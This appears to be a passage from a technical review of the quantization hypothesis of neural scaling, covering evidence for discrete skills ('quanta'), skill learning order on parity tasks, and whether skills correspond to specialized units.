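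*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) looked for individual quanta, the discrete skills it proposes that networks learn, by grouping 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their loss gradients in the smallest Pythia model. Many groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, while the loss curve predicted −1.08. The paper puts the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so α, the exponent for how loss falls with parameters, could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. A tenfold increase in parameters would then remove between 9 and 64 percent of the avoidable loss. Because this range is so wide, the agreement is only weak support for the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training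 steps.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for discrete skills during training. It splits changes in the loss along different directions in weight space and groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. In both arithmetic and English text, it found groups with interpretable breakthroughs that the overall loss curve did not reveal. Because the method selects examples that change together, it would be useful to check whether new examples of the same concept also improve at the same time.

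*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extended the theory to skills that build on one another. In this extension, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by how often the data require it. On 64 equally complex parity tasks, more frequent tasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

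They also trained networks on tasks that combine two parities with a NAND operation, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. A network that has learned only one of the parities can predict the output when that parity is 0 but does no better than chance when it is 1, so its average loss is half a bit. On one task, the loss levelled off near this value and fell again when the network learned the other parity.

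Frequency could also reverse the order in which networks learned the tasks. They learned the simple tasks first when the composed tasks built from them were only slightly more common, but learned most of the composed tasks first when those were five times as common as the simple ones. A skill that seems like a prerequisite to a person may therefore not be one for the network.

### Are quanta groups of specialized units?

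Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible computational module, which suggests a group of units with its own role. However, their method groups tokens rather than units. Two tokens with similar gradients probably rely on some of the same weights, but those weights could be spread across the whole network. Minniti and colleagues define quanta as functions and make no assumption about which units compute them.

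Some evidence also counts against identifying a skill with a fixed group of neurons. Biderman and colleagues describe work in which Tigges and others tracked known mechanisms across checkpoints and model sizes. The mechanisms stayed broadly the same, but the neurons involved changed considerably. In the committee machine, by contrast, a specialized unit normally keeps its role.

Discrete skills may involve specialized units but do not require them. Even a network with one hidden unit can learn a parity function suddenly, so the abrupt drops on the parity tasks could occur because the network searches for each task's relevant inputs separately. Ablation could show whether each skill has its own units, but not whether those units were interchangeable before the network learned the skills.

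### What a specialization account should predict

A specialization account could predict the time of a jump from measurements on the plateau. Suppose the normalized difference between two attention heads is 0.001 and doubles every 1,000 steps while the loss is flat. After ten doublings it reaches about 1, so the loss should fall roughly 10,000 steps after the measurement. If the loss falls after only 3,000 steps, either the account is wrong or the experimenter measured the wrong heads. Forecasts for wide networks would need a different growth law.

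The quantization hypothesis already implies that models learn common skills first, so a prediction about the order of skills is useful only if it goes beyond frequency. For example, specialization theory could predict that a model will learn one of two equally common and equally difficult skills first because the units involved in that skill differ more at initialization. The order should then change with the random seed, and an experimenter could reverse it by changing those initial differences.

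A data threshold is harder to derive because the theory's formulas require a known teacher. Under the quantization hypothesis, calculating the threshold requires only a skill's frequency in the training data and the number of relevant examples needed to learn it. If that number is 1,000 and one training example in a million uses the skill, the threshold is a billion examples. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting capabilities from such frequencies, although it would be difficult to estimate them for a skill that no model has yet.

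According to Biderman and colleagues, developers routinely predict a large model's loss before training, and researchers have recently predicted some benchmark results too, but they rarely predict other behavior in advance. Chen and colleagues identified the onset of grammar by finding the sharpest bends in completed curves. Minniti and colleagues tested their predictions about order on small artificial tasks. None of these studies used differences between units to predict when a large language model would acquire a skill.
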